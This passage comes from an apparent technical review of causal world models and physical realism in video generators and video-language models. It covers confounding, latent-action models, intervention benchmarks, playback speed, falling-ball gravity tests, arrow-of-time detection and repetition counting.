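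P(alarm | do(open)) = Σ P(alarm | open, pressure) · P(pressure)

The sum weights high and low pressure by how common each is overall (0.5), not by how common each is when the valve is open (0.9 and 0.1), and so gives 0.5. The recordings contain the numbers for this formula but don't show that pressure is the only common cause.

### Recorded actions and hidden reasons

Recording the actions does not by itself solve the problem, because the film of the plant shows every movement of the valve but not why the operators moved it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves that when an agent intervenes, a world model trained only on observed transitions has an average squared error of at least the square of the gap between its prediction and the correct mean. In the plant that gap is 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24, so the model has an extra squared error of 0.0576 that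 no amount of operators' logs can reduce. In a system with several connected parts, the error passes from one to the next and can grow, shrink or cancel out.

The footage with recorded movements that NVIDIA added to the training of *Cosmos 3* therefore has the same kind of limit. It can show what a driver's braking causes if the model also receives data on whatever made the driver brake, or if the braking was unrelated to any hidden factor that affects the outcome. If a driver brakes because of a siren that the microphone didn't pick up, the recording is misleading about what the braking caused.

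Observational and interventional predictions coincide when the model receives everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and each action sometimes occurs in each situation. Much everyday physics comes close to meeting these conditions. For example, people who film balls rolling off tables seldom choose a ball because of something invisible that also affects how it falls. So the theorem doesn't prevent a video generator from learning mechanics by watching. It matters most for footage of people and animals, whose reasons for acting are often not visible.

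Data can also fail to meet the requirement that each action occur in each situation. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases, exactly the same rate as labels based on hue.

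They also prove that if two rules fit everything the observations could ever contain but disagree on some share of the interventions, no method of learning from those observations can guarantee an expected error below half that share. Well-chosen interventions removed the ambiguity. On average, 13.6 edits per image were enough to certify which features a network responded to, provided the true account was among the candidates.

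### Testing video generators with interventions

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators respond correctly when someone changes a scene. They built 50 scenes in the 3D program Blender in which one event sets off others, as in a run of falling dominoes. For each test they removed, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and simulated the scene again to find the correct new outcome. They then gave nine open video generators the first frame of each version and a text description of the scene that left out the events to come. Changing an object's mass doesn't alter the frame, so only the text conveyed that change.

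The researchers compared the two generated videos in 225 such pairs, 75 with a change of mass and 50 with each of the other changes. They used two scores that run from 0 to 1. Effect measures whether motion starts or stops where the change should make it start or stop, and Preserve measures whether motion that the change should not affect stays the same. Effect was low for all nine generators and all four kinds of change, and the best Preserve scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30. In some pairs, the two videos were nearly identical although the change should have had large consequences. In others, they differed in the wrong way.

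These generators can't be relied on to predict what would happen if a block were heavier. But their scores are weaker evidence about what they have learned of cause and effect, because most of the videos failed before they could test it. In an audit of 90 videos, the first failure in 84.4% was that the scene became inconsistent or an expected event didn't occur. If a domino dissolves before it falls, the video can't show whether the generator would have had it knock over the next one. The test also accepts only one outcome per scene, although a single frame and a short text may not specify friction or bounce.

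*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) allows for such uncertainty by simulating three outcomes with different physical parameters and scoring each generated video against the closest. The benchmark contains photorealistic scenes in which an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. It varies the scene, the kind of object, its appearance and, except in the scenes with a hidden object, the camera's viewpoint. Eight open models received either one frame or five.

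A video counted as a success only if its background, motion, object appearance, object shape and physical plausibility all passed thresholds set with the help of human ratings. Success rates ranged from 1% to 36%. MiniMax-H3 had the highest rate, followed by NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which reached 30% when it received five frames. With five frames, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 succeeded 14% of the time, less often than the 2-billion-parameter version, which succeeded 23% of the time.

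Begiristain and colleagues measured sensitivity to an intervention by dividing how much video quality varied between versions of a scene by how much it varied between random seeds. Changing the appearance mattered least, but for two models, MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5, even recolouring the object changed the quality at least as much as a new seed did. Changing the viewpoint had large effects on every model. Giving a model five frames, which show the initial speed and direction, lowered its sensitivity in 10 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two.

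This measure shows how consistent a generator's quality is across versions of a scene, not whether the outcome changes correctly. A generator that failed equally badly on every version would score as perfectly consistent. The results for viewpoint are the most informative, since moving a camera does not affect how a ball falls. They suggest that the models' predictions depend on visual features irrelevant to the event. But some of the variation may come from difficulty drawing objects from unusual angles, because the measure averages motion with appearance and shape.

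The Causal Hierarchy Theorem doesn't explain the failures in either benchmark. A simulator can produce any amount of footage in which mass, size and viewpoint vary independently of everything else, leaving no hidden common causes in the generator's training data. Better data, or better training on the existing data, might therefore fix these failures, whereas more film of the valve would never reveal its effect.

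### Inferring unrecorded actions from video

Developers who want to train robots on video without recorded actions have tried to infer the actions from the frames. A latent-action model does this with two networks. The inverse model receives two successive frames, o and o′, and compresses the difference between them into a short code z, the latent action. The forward model receives only o and z and tries to reproduce o′. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

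‖o′ − ô′‖²

where ô′ is the reconstructed frame. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains why z should resemble an action. Only the inverse model receives o′, so it has to pass on what changed in very little space, and in a video without distractions the agent's action is the most compact description of the change. Other systems can then train on the inferred codes as if they were recorded actions.

But the code describes whatever changes the picture most, which may not be the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a latent-action model built from linear maps amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Without outside disturbances, and with a code of the right size, the model recovers the true action even though it never receives one. If a robot's arm changes the picture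 with a variance of 1, and a shaking camera changes it in an unrelated direction with a variance of 4, a code made of a single number will describe the camera's movement instead of the arm's.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, analyse this by separating the agent's state s from everything else in view, ξ. If h turns the two into a picture, the change between frames is

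o′ − o = [h(s′, ξ) − h(s, ξ)] + [h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)]

The left bracket is the effect of the action, and the right bracket is the effect of the changing surroundings. The forward model has to reproduce both, and it gets information about the new surroundings ξ′ only from z. Lee and colleagues prove that if the surroundings vary in every direction of the picture space, z cannot be independent of ξ′ in any linear model that minimises the error.

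They also demonstrated the leak in LAPA, an existing latent-action model, using robot videos and versions from another dataset in which the robot had been redrawn as a different one making the same movements. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the redrawn one, then had the forward model predict the next frame from the original current frame and the resulting code. If the code had contained only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot. It looked like the redrawn robot instead, so the code had also carried over much of the next frame's appearance. The prediction's similarity to the correct next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary reconstruction, which corresponds to about five times the squared error. Its similarity to the frame with the redrawn robot was only 1.9 decibels below the model's usual result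 for such frames, or about 1.5 times the squared error.

Several remedies reduce the leak. Lee and colleagues show that the disturbance depends on how often the surroundings change and how strongly the model's image features respond to those changes, so features that respond less to the background help. Training the code to predict a few recorded actions also helps, as do language descriptions and several camera views of the same movement. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that when disturbances are correlated with actions over time, learning the controllable part of a scene from video can take exponentially more data than learning it from recordings labeled with actions. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to do without labels by dividing the scene into objects, since background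 motion that accompanies an action can be mistaken for it.

Even if a latent-action model identified every opening of the valve, the valve problem would remain, since the alarm would still follow 74% of the time. The analysis by Lee and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent's choice depends only on its own state and not on anything else that affects the picture. In the plant, however, the operators respond to a pressure that also drives the alarm.

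### Learning to experiment from passive data

The strongest reply is that passively collected data can include experimental results. If the operators set the valve by coin toss on some days and recorded this in the log, anyone who reads the log can learn that the valve has no effect. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) compare this to reading a scientific paper, where the results are still experimental even though the reader did not run the experiment. They are responding to Pearl's claim that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association.

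They go further and argue that a model can learn from such records how to investigate causes that the records don't contain. Suppose an expert works with many different systems. In each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to reach a goal. A model that imitates the expert can learn the routine of trying every variable, because it is always the same. In a new system, this routine gives the model the information it needs to act well. The model must still generalise the expert's way of using the results, and nothing in the theory of causation rules that out.

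Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument in simulated systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links and strengths changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in the training systems, even indirectly, but in the test systems D was the most important influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. The agent still came close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy significantly more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

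In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen an expert investigate.

Another set of tests used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could use a "magic wand" to change an object's features and find out which one mattered. Imitation worked much better here if the agent also learned to predict explanations in words, such as that the object was correct because of its shape. Explanations helped even when the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in all three features. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three.

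The researchers also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features were ever relevant. The model could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

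This reply refutes the claim that passive training can never produce causal competence. It is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem because the training data included the results of interventions, and the agent intervened to learn about each new system. Observation alone at test time was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues add that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, that hidden common causes remain a problem, and that active learning is often more effective. Their argument suits text better than video, because people who write about experiments usually say what they changed and why. A clip of someone opening a valve rarely shows whether they were running a test or responding to the gauge, and a video generator that only continues clips cannot open the valve itself to see what happens.

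### What robust agents must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to cope well with change. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best possible policy. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from its policies. When regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and for an optimal agent it is zero. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

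A bet on the plant's alarm illustrates the proof. A correct bet on the alarm pays 2, a correct bet on silence pays 1, and a wrong bet pays nothing, so the alarm is the better bet when its probability is above 1/3. Suppose the bettor knows that the engineers will open the valve with probability p and otherwise switch the alarm off. The alarm's probability is then p × P(alarm | do(open)). As p rises, an optimal bettor switches from silence to the alarm at p = 0.67 if the valve has no effect, and at p = 0.45 if the valve controls the alarm as in the plant with the coin. We can therefore vary p, find where the bettor switches, and calculate the effect of opening the valve. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of interventions to recover every causal link that matters for the reward.

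The bettor can't have learned the right threshold from film of the valve and the alarm alone, because the film is consistent with both answers. The result and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem therefore together imply that no agent can become robust to all such changes from observational data alone. It also needs correct causal assumptions, which may be built into its design.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, which are changes that set or transform a variable without regard to the others, and its policy must suit whichever change has occurred. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the reward function must be known. A real agent that copes with a handful of changes may meet none of these assumptions. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects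 only the spread of the reward and not its average. It is about what can be inferred from the agent's behaviour, and doesn't require the network to contain a causal diagram.

The most important condition for robots is that the agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This holds for a forecaster who bets on the alarm, but not for an operator who opens the valve to lower the pressure. It also fails for the agents in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, whose actions changed the variables that determined their rewards. Those agents started with no causal model of each new system and had to build one from their first few interventions.

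## Speed, order and rhythm in models that make or watch video

A video generator trained on clips whose playback speed isn't reliably recorded can learn what a falling ball looks like at many speeds without learning which speed is real.

### Mixed speeds in the training footage

Footage from the web includes slow motion, ordinary film and time-lapse. Gao and colleagues point out that developers convert all of it to standard frame rates and typically give the model no record of the real speed. Let r be the playback speed, so that r is 1 for real time, 0.25 for quarter-speed slow motion and 100 for a time-lapse that squeezes 100 seconds into one. A generator that receives a prompt c but not r learns a mixture over the unknown speeds:

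p(video | c) = Σ P(r | c) · p(video | c, r)

Suppose 60% of the training clips of a ball falling two metres run in real time and 40% run at quarter speed. At 24 frames per second, the ball lands after about 15 frames in the first group and 61 in the second. A generator that learned this distribution perfectly would make 60% of its videos at one speed and 40% at the other. More clips in the same proportions would not show which group ran in real time.

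The weights P(r | c) depend on the subject. When Gao and colleagues prompted OpenAI's Sora 2 for a hummingbird hawk-moth darting between blossoms, the video showed the moth in extreme slow motion, although the prompt didn't mention speed. Film-makers often use slow motion for wings that beat this fast, so the generator may have reproduced the usual playback speed for that subject.

The mixture of playback speeds in the training data can explain only some errors. Each training clip runs at one speed, except where an editor changed it for effect, so a model that learned the data perfectly would choose one speed for each video and keep to it. Unlabelled data should therefore make speeds vary between videos. If the speed drifts within a video, or two objects in the same shot seem to play at different speeds, the error has another cause.

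*Seeing Fast and Slow* instead argues that models never learn what speed is because standard training sets consist mostly of footage shot at 24 to 60 frames per second, so models rarely encounter similar events at very different speeds. In both accounts, the models lack information about speed. But neither group tested how unlabelled slow motion in the training footage affects a generator's default speed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

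### Estimating the physical frame rate

To measure speed, Gao and colleagues trained a network, the Visual Chronometer, to estimate a video's physical frame rate from the frames alone. They started with footage whose true rate they could verify, such as high-speed research recordings and driving videos synchronised with other sensors. They interpolated this footage to 240 frames per second and then removed frames. Keeping every tenth frame, for example, gives a clip with a physical frame rate of 24 frames per second.

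Frames picked in this way can be unnaturally sharp, so the researchers also averaged neighbouring frames to imitate motion blur. In other versions they took different columns of the picture from slightly different moments, as many digital sensors do. The result was 465,535 clips at 18 rates from 2 to 240 frames per second. Training minimised the average of

(log y − log ŷ)²

where y is the true rate and ŷ the estimate. Because of the logarithms, guessing 60 for a true rate of 30 counts as much as guessing 30 for a true rate of 15.

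A version for rates between 12 and 60 frames per second had an average error of 3.46, or 9%, on 4,000 clips from sources not in its training data. Without simulated blur and sensor readout, the error rose to 5.12.

General vision-language models did much worse than the Visual Chronometer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong by 43% on average, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash answered 30 frames per second for every clip. Such models usually sample only some of a video's frames, which changes the time between them, so the researchers also supplied all 128 frames as separate images. Gemini's average answer then dropped to about 5 frames per second, an error of 90%. The comparison with the Visual Chronometer isn't exact. For nearly all the vision-language models, the average answer and the average error, both in frames per second, add up to exactly 50. This implies that the true rates of their clips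 averaged 50, whereas the full test set averages 38.81. But this difference cannot explain an error of 90% or an identical answer for every clip.

The researchers then used the Visual Chronometer to audit 16 video generators. They wrote 100 prompts, each with at least one moving subject and no words such as "slow motion", and ran every generator at its default settings. For each video, they averaged the estimates from overlapping 32-frame windows. In this selection of results, playback speed is the nominal rate divided by the physical rate, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimated rate divided by its mean.

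| Generator | Nominal rate | Physical rate | Playback speed | Spread between videos | Spread within a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 36.21 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 24 | 35.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Kling-o3 | 24 | 30.04 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 24 | 26.28 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 24 | 38.26 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
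| LTX-Video | 24 | 46.52 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

All 16 generators had a higher physical frame rate, on average, than the nominal one, so their videos tend to play in slow motion. Videos from Veo 3.1 Fast ran at about two thirds of real speed, and those from LTX-Video at about half.

Gao and colleagues suggest that LTX-Video's main problem may be the wrong nominal frame rate, because its speed is comparatively steady, and that saving its videos at about 46.5 frames per second might be enough to fix it. This would correct the average speed, but a spread of 0.33 is a standard deviation of about 15 frames per second, so many videos would still be visibly too fast or too slow. The nominal rate may also have improved the small Wan model's result. Alibaba's report describes training on clips at 16 frames per second, while the audit treats the output as 24 frames per second, which would speed up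 the learned motion by half.

A mixture of unlabelled speeds would produce this kind of spread between videos. The spread within videos is smaller, ranging from 0.10 to 0.17 across all the generators, and part of it probably comes from the Visual Chronometer, which makes errors even on real footage.

*Seeing Fast and Slow* independently tested the Visual Chronometer on 111 real videos whose playback speed was stated online. The Visual Chronometer was typically off by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 1.9 for the study's own estimator and 1.6 for human experts, who adjusted the playback until the motion looked natural. The study attributes the Visual Chronometer's error to the narrow range of speeds in its training footage, nearly all of which was shot at 60 frames per second or less. The audit is therefore more reliable for videos near normal speed than for extreme slow motion.

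Human judgments support the audit's general direction. Gao and colleagues asked more than 15 people to compare versions of generated videos in pairs. From 1,490 comparisons, they calculated preference scores of 19.0% for the original, 44.2% for a version replayed at a single corrected speed, and 36.9% for a version with each segment's speed corrected separately. Under the statistical model behind these scores, people would prefer the single correction to the original in about 70% of direct comparisons (44.2/(44.2 + 19.0)). The researchers suspect that the separate corrections scored lower than the single one because changes in playback speed within a short video look jerky.

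### Falling balls

Gravity offers a way to check a video's speed that doesn't depend on a trained network. Without air resistance, an object dropped from height h lands after t = √(2h/g) seconds, so g can be calculated from the height and duration of a fall as g = 2h/t². In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) applied this to six video generators. They rendered 75 opening frames, each with a sports ball at a known height between 0.5 and 4 metres, and had each generator continue every scene four times. A tracking program then found the moment of impact.

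A fall of two metres takes √(4/9.81) = 0.64 seconds on Earth, or about 15 frames at 24 frames per second. In videos from Wan 5B, a five-billion-parameter version of Wan, the effective gravity averaged 1.81 m/s². At that value the same fall takes √(4/1.81) = 1.49 seconds, or about 36 frames. Averages for the six generators ranged from 1.51 m/s² for Cosmos 14B to 2.27 for Veo 3, so the balls fell roughly as they would on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. Thozhiyoor and colleagues give a range of 0.38 to 2.27, but the lowest value comes from another generator that also received the ball's correct path as a guide.

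A slow clock could explain these falls. If a video stretches time by a factor s, a fall that should take t seconds takes st, and the apparent gravity is

2h/(st)² = g/s²

An apparent gravity of 1.81 m/s² therefore corresponds to s = √(9.81/1.81), or about 2.3. An error in scale could have the same effect, since a ball takes about 2.3 times as long to fall 10.8 metres as to fall 2 metres. The researchers tried to rule this out by adding the drop height, ball diameter, camera position and value of g to the prompt. Wan 5B's average apparent gravity rose only to 2.06 m/s², and Veo 3's fell from 2.27 to 1.63 m/s².

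A slow clock is only part of the problem, because speeding up all of a generator's videos by the same factor doesn't make gravity consistent across them. Thozhiyoor and colleagues calculated such a factor from 30 scenes and applied it to the other 45. For Wan 5B, the factor was 2.43, and it raised the average gravity to 10.24 m/s², close to Earth's. But individual falls still ranged from 1.76 to 49.15 m/s². Using the same factor s for every video multiplies every value of g by s², so the ratios between them don't change.

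They also tried a separate factor for each scene, calculated from two of its four videos and applied to the other two. They report no substantial improvement, but by their figures Veo 3's results did improve substantially. The middle half of its values ran from 4.2 to 13.7 m/s² with the common factor and from 8.6 to 11.1 m/s² with separate factors. Wan 5B's range was still wide with separate factors, at 9.7 to 20.0 m/s². Veo 3 may therefore show each scene at a fairly repeatable speed, as expected under the mixture account. But a generator that made every fall last the same time, regardless of height, would also produce this result.

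The audit by Gao and colleagues suggests a much smaller slowdown. For the five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, it gives s = 32.81/24, or about 1.37, which would reduce the apparent gravity only to about 5.2 m/s². So either the balls fall too slowly even after accounting for the generator's usual slowdown, or the training footage shows falling objects in slow motion unusually often.

A test with two balls can help to distinguish a slow clock from incorrect motion. The researchers placed two identical balls side by side at heights h₁ and h₂. With correct physics and a clock slowed by any factor s, the balls take s√(2h₁/g) and s√(2h₂/g) seconds to land, so

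t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

A ball dropped from four metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from one metre. This ratio doesn't depend on the video's time scale, the strength of gravity or the size of the scene, so 22 frames and 11 would be correct, and so would 50 and 25. Across 50 scenes, all five generators in this test deviated systematically from the correct ratio.

The researchers also measured how long each ball took to cover the distance that the lower ball fell. Two balls that are released together and fall correctly should take the same number of frames, even if the video speeds up or slows down. In Veo 3's videos the upper ball took 6.7 frames longer on average, and in Wan 5B's it took 4.2 frames less. Changes in video speed alone can't explain these differences, but late releases may account for some of them, because the prompt asked for two balls dropped from different heights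 without saying that they should be released together.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 100 rendered clips of single balls falling at the correct speed. Training took about six hours on two graphics processors and raised Wan 5B's average effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², or 65% of the true value, although individual falls still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. They also used an existing method to retrain the whole model on the same clips, at a lower resolution to save computing, and the average reached only 4.07.

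The adapter also helped in scenes unlike its training clips. In scenes with two balls, the average difference in timing shrank from 4.2 frames to about one, and the most extreme differences shrank from 35 frames to 8. On 361 real scenes of objects falling onto cluttered surfaces, the error in the object's path dropped from 0.148 to 0.127.

The result with two balls suggests that the adapter learned more from its 100 clips than to show such scenes in real time, because speeding up the whole video would not correct the timing of the upper ball relative to the lower one. Thozhiyoor and colleagues think that the generator already had relevant knowledge but weighted it wrongly. They suspect that slow-motion training footage, coarse time steps and rewards for attractive video contributed, but they did not test these causes separately.

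### Telling forward from reversed video

Every clip preserves the order of events, though not always their speed. A model that can't tell whether a video runs forwards or backwards is therefore usually failing to use information it has received. The exceptions are motions that look the same both ways, such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum.

*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on an earlier experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips forwards and in reverse. The viewers were wrong about 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. They were right 61.1% of the time on clips of back-and-forth motion, so the researchers removed those. The researchers kept 212 clips of events such as falls, explosions and objects being cut, on which people were right 89.2% of the time.

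Half the videos in the test run backwards, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 scored 56.1%, GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result with 61.1%. Most of the models leaned towards "forward", which GPT-4o answered for 87% of the videos. That is a reasonable guess for ordinary footage, but it doesn't help in this test.

Neither more frames nor more reasoning solved the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all 30, while a larger reasoning budget lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 58.7%. Two open models still scored near 50% after training on up to 5,000 labelled examples.

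In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, some of the same researchers later located the fault (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They examined the three parts of a typical vision-language model: an encoder that turns frames into numerical features, a projector that converts the features into a form the language model can use, and the language model that writes the answer. They trained a small classifier to read the direction of time directly from the encoder's features. It scored between 49.5% and 50.7% with encoders that mainly process frames one at a time, and 88.8% with V-JEPA-H, which processes groups of frames together.

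The projector can then lose what the encoder has captured. One common design, the Q-Former, summarises the whole video in a fixed number of vectors, and models that used it stayed near 50%. A projector that kept the time steps separate brought a complete model to 95.1%. Another that averaged neighbouring time steps reached 91.8%, but only 78.8% with a quarter as many vectors. Training to match videos with captions also lowered the classifier's score for one encoder from 81.1% to 49.5%.

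The best complete model scored 98.1%, above the human result, but only 50.7% without reversed clips in its training, so it needed labelled examples as well as a suitable design. These labels are easy to produce because a program can reverse any clip. The model's training included clips from Moments in Time, the collection the test clips came from, but the version that scored 95.1% had trained only on reversed clips from a different collection, so missing footage was evidently not the obstacle.

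An encoder's training task also affects how much its features change when a video is reversed. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares an encoder's features for a clip with its features for the same clip in reverse, on a similarity scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting abstract features of video. It was 0.62 for VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, and 0.85 for VideoPrism. The ranking was the same on a second set of videos.

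Developers can also reward a model for interpreting forward and reversed frames differently. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*. The largest gains in accuracy were more than 20% on their own test of temporal direction and more than 10% on standard questions about videos.

Direction in space can be as hard for these models as direction in time. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) presents a task of naming which of six camera movements a video shows, where guessing would score 16.7%. People scored 98%. The eight models tested scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

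Some newer open models do use the order of frames. In *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate clips of gears, pouring liquids, hidden cups and other changing scenes, with questions whose answers depend mostly on what happens during the clip. The best of 11 models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% correctly, compared with 28.1% for always choosing the most common answer. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two strongest models in that comparison by about 10 percentage points. Showing only the last frame lowered the scores of three of five models by 14 to 15 points, after an adjustment for guessing. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

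Most of these models could follow a scene but couldn't predict how it would change. On questions such as which gears would reverse if the driving gear did, eight of the 11 scored within six points of the baseline.

### Patterns that exist only across frames

In most videos, a single frame shows much of what is happening. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) removed these clues by hiding words and pictures in moving noise. The black and white dots inside the outline of a word drift one way while the dots around it drift the other. Each frame looks like random noise, but people see the word when the dots move.

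Six people identified 98% of the 451 videos, while every vision-language model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The four models tested at up to 30 frames per second still recognised nothing, so sparse sampling of frames does not fully explain the result. Sparse sampling would be enough to cause such a failure, since people also scored 0% at one frame per second.

Two open models still scored 0% after training on 400 of these videos, so Upadhyay and colleagues blamed the models' architecture. That is too few videos to establish this, but another of their experiments supports it better. They used a standard motion-detection program to find the boundaries between differently moving dots and drew these boundaries into the frames. GPT-4o's score then rose to 59.1%, so it could recognise many of the shapes once another program had compared the frames.

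Rhythm requires a model to follow a pattern over a longer time. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested whether models could count between 1 and 20 repetitions. They cut 32,233 clips from exercise videos and generated 10,000 more in which one feature changed regularly, such as a swinging pendulum, a flashing disc or a dot moving round a ring.

On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, a specialised counting program came within one of the correct count 65.6% of the time. The best of seven general models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, did so 22.2% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so 4.9% of the time. On the generated clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, none of the seven came within one of the correct count.

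Aliasing is part of the explanation. Most of the models received 16 frames per clip, which is less than one frame per repetition when a clip shows 20 repetitions. When Cosmos-Reason2-8B received eight frames per repetition instead of one, its average error at 20 repetitions fell from 14.0 to 4.6. That was still larger than its error of 2.5 at five repetitions, also with eight frames per repetition.

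Khoshnoodi and Bargal then trained a simple linear classifier to read the repetition count from the internal state that produces the answer in each of the two best models. For exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the classifier was within one of the correct count 45.6% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, compared with 19.4% for the model's own answers on the same clips. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 39.4% and 4.7%. The models' answers clustered on a few numbers, whatever the video showed. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but the classifier kept its advantage after the researchers accounted for clip length.

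On the generated clips, the classifier's count was within one of the correct number more than 90% of the time. But each clip lasts four seconds and supplies 16 frames, so a clip with more than eight repetitions has fewer than two frames for each, too few to follow them reliably. The classifier may have relied on some other pattern that distinguishes the counts in such uniform clips. The exercise videos are therefore better evidence that the models contain more information about rhythm than their answers show.

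### Repairs for speed

Replaying a video at a corrected speed and adding the gravity adapter both helped measurably, but neither lets a user choose the speed. *Seeing Fast and Slow* tests a method that lets users choose the speed by labelling footage with its estimated speed and training a generator on the labels.

The labels come from two networks, one of which detects changes of speed within a video. Slowing a video down together with its original sound lowers the pitch, so a program could find more than 8,000 speed changes from the audio. The network learned to detect such changes from the pictures alone and was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Gemini 2.5.

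The other network estimates the speed itself. For many of its training videos nobody knew the true speed, but a program could accelerate any of them by a known factor k. If V is the original clip, Vᵏ the accelerated one and f the network's estimate, training minimised

[log f(Vᵏ) − log(k · f(V))]²

so that the estimate for a clip at double speed would be twice the estimate for the original. This rule fixes the ratios between speeds but not the speeds themselves, since doubling every estimate would satisfy it equally well. More unlabelled video could not remove this ambiguity. The researchers removed it with a small set of videos whose speed they knew.

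They used the two networks to assemble SloMo-44K, a set of 44,632 slow-motion clips with estimated speeds. They adapted a Wan generator to take one of ten speed settings as an additional input, from a hundredth of real speed up to real time. In tests on 56 pictures with prompts, higher settings produced more motion from frame to frame. The original generator, given the speed in words, produced similar amounts of motion for "slow-motion" and "ultra slow-motion".

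The generator needed real slow-motion footage. When the researchers trained it on ordinary footage that they had slowed down artificially, the motion stuttered. On a measure of distance from real slow-motion video, where lower is better, it scored 1,393, compared with 1,114 after training on SloMo-44K. Slowing down ordinary footage can't recover the moments between frames, because the camera never recorded them.

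This experiment shows that the setting controls relative speed, but not that the speeds are accurate. The researchers checked that motion increased with the setting, but didn't check whether a ball at the real-time setting falls in the correct number of frames. The settings also don't include time-lapse, and the labels come from an estimator that is typically off by a factor of 1.9.

Gao and colleagues propose two further steps, which they have not tested. Developers could label entire training sets with estimated physical frame rates and give the generator this rate as an input, instead of the rate recorded in the video file, which Meta and NVIDIA have used. They could also use the Visual Chronometer as a reward during later training, so that a generator scores higher when its motion matches the requested speed. This reward would pass on the Visual Chronometer's errors to the generator.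 If the Visual Chronometer mistook a slow-motion splash for a real-time one, the generator would learn to make splashes that cause the same mistake.

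## Which physical laws generated videos break, and how this is measured

A generated video can play at the right speed and still show a ball bouncing higher than the point it fell from. Researchers look for such errors in four main ways, and a video can pass one test but fail another. They compare generated videos with film of a real experiment, collect judgments from people or other models, measure the motion and check it against a physical law, or generate the same scene many times and count the outcomes.

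### Comparison with filmed experiments

In the most direct test, Physics-IQ, a generator receives one frame of a filmed experiment and continues it, and a program scores the result from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the real footage. *SPAR* (2026) uses the current version, which it describes as having 66 scenes, each filmed from three viewpoints.

Three of the four measures behind the score compare the regions of the picture where something moves:

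overlap = (area that moves in both videos) / (area that moves in either)

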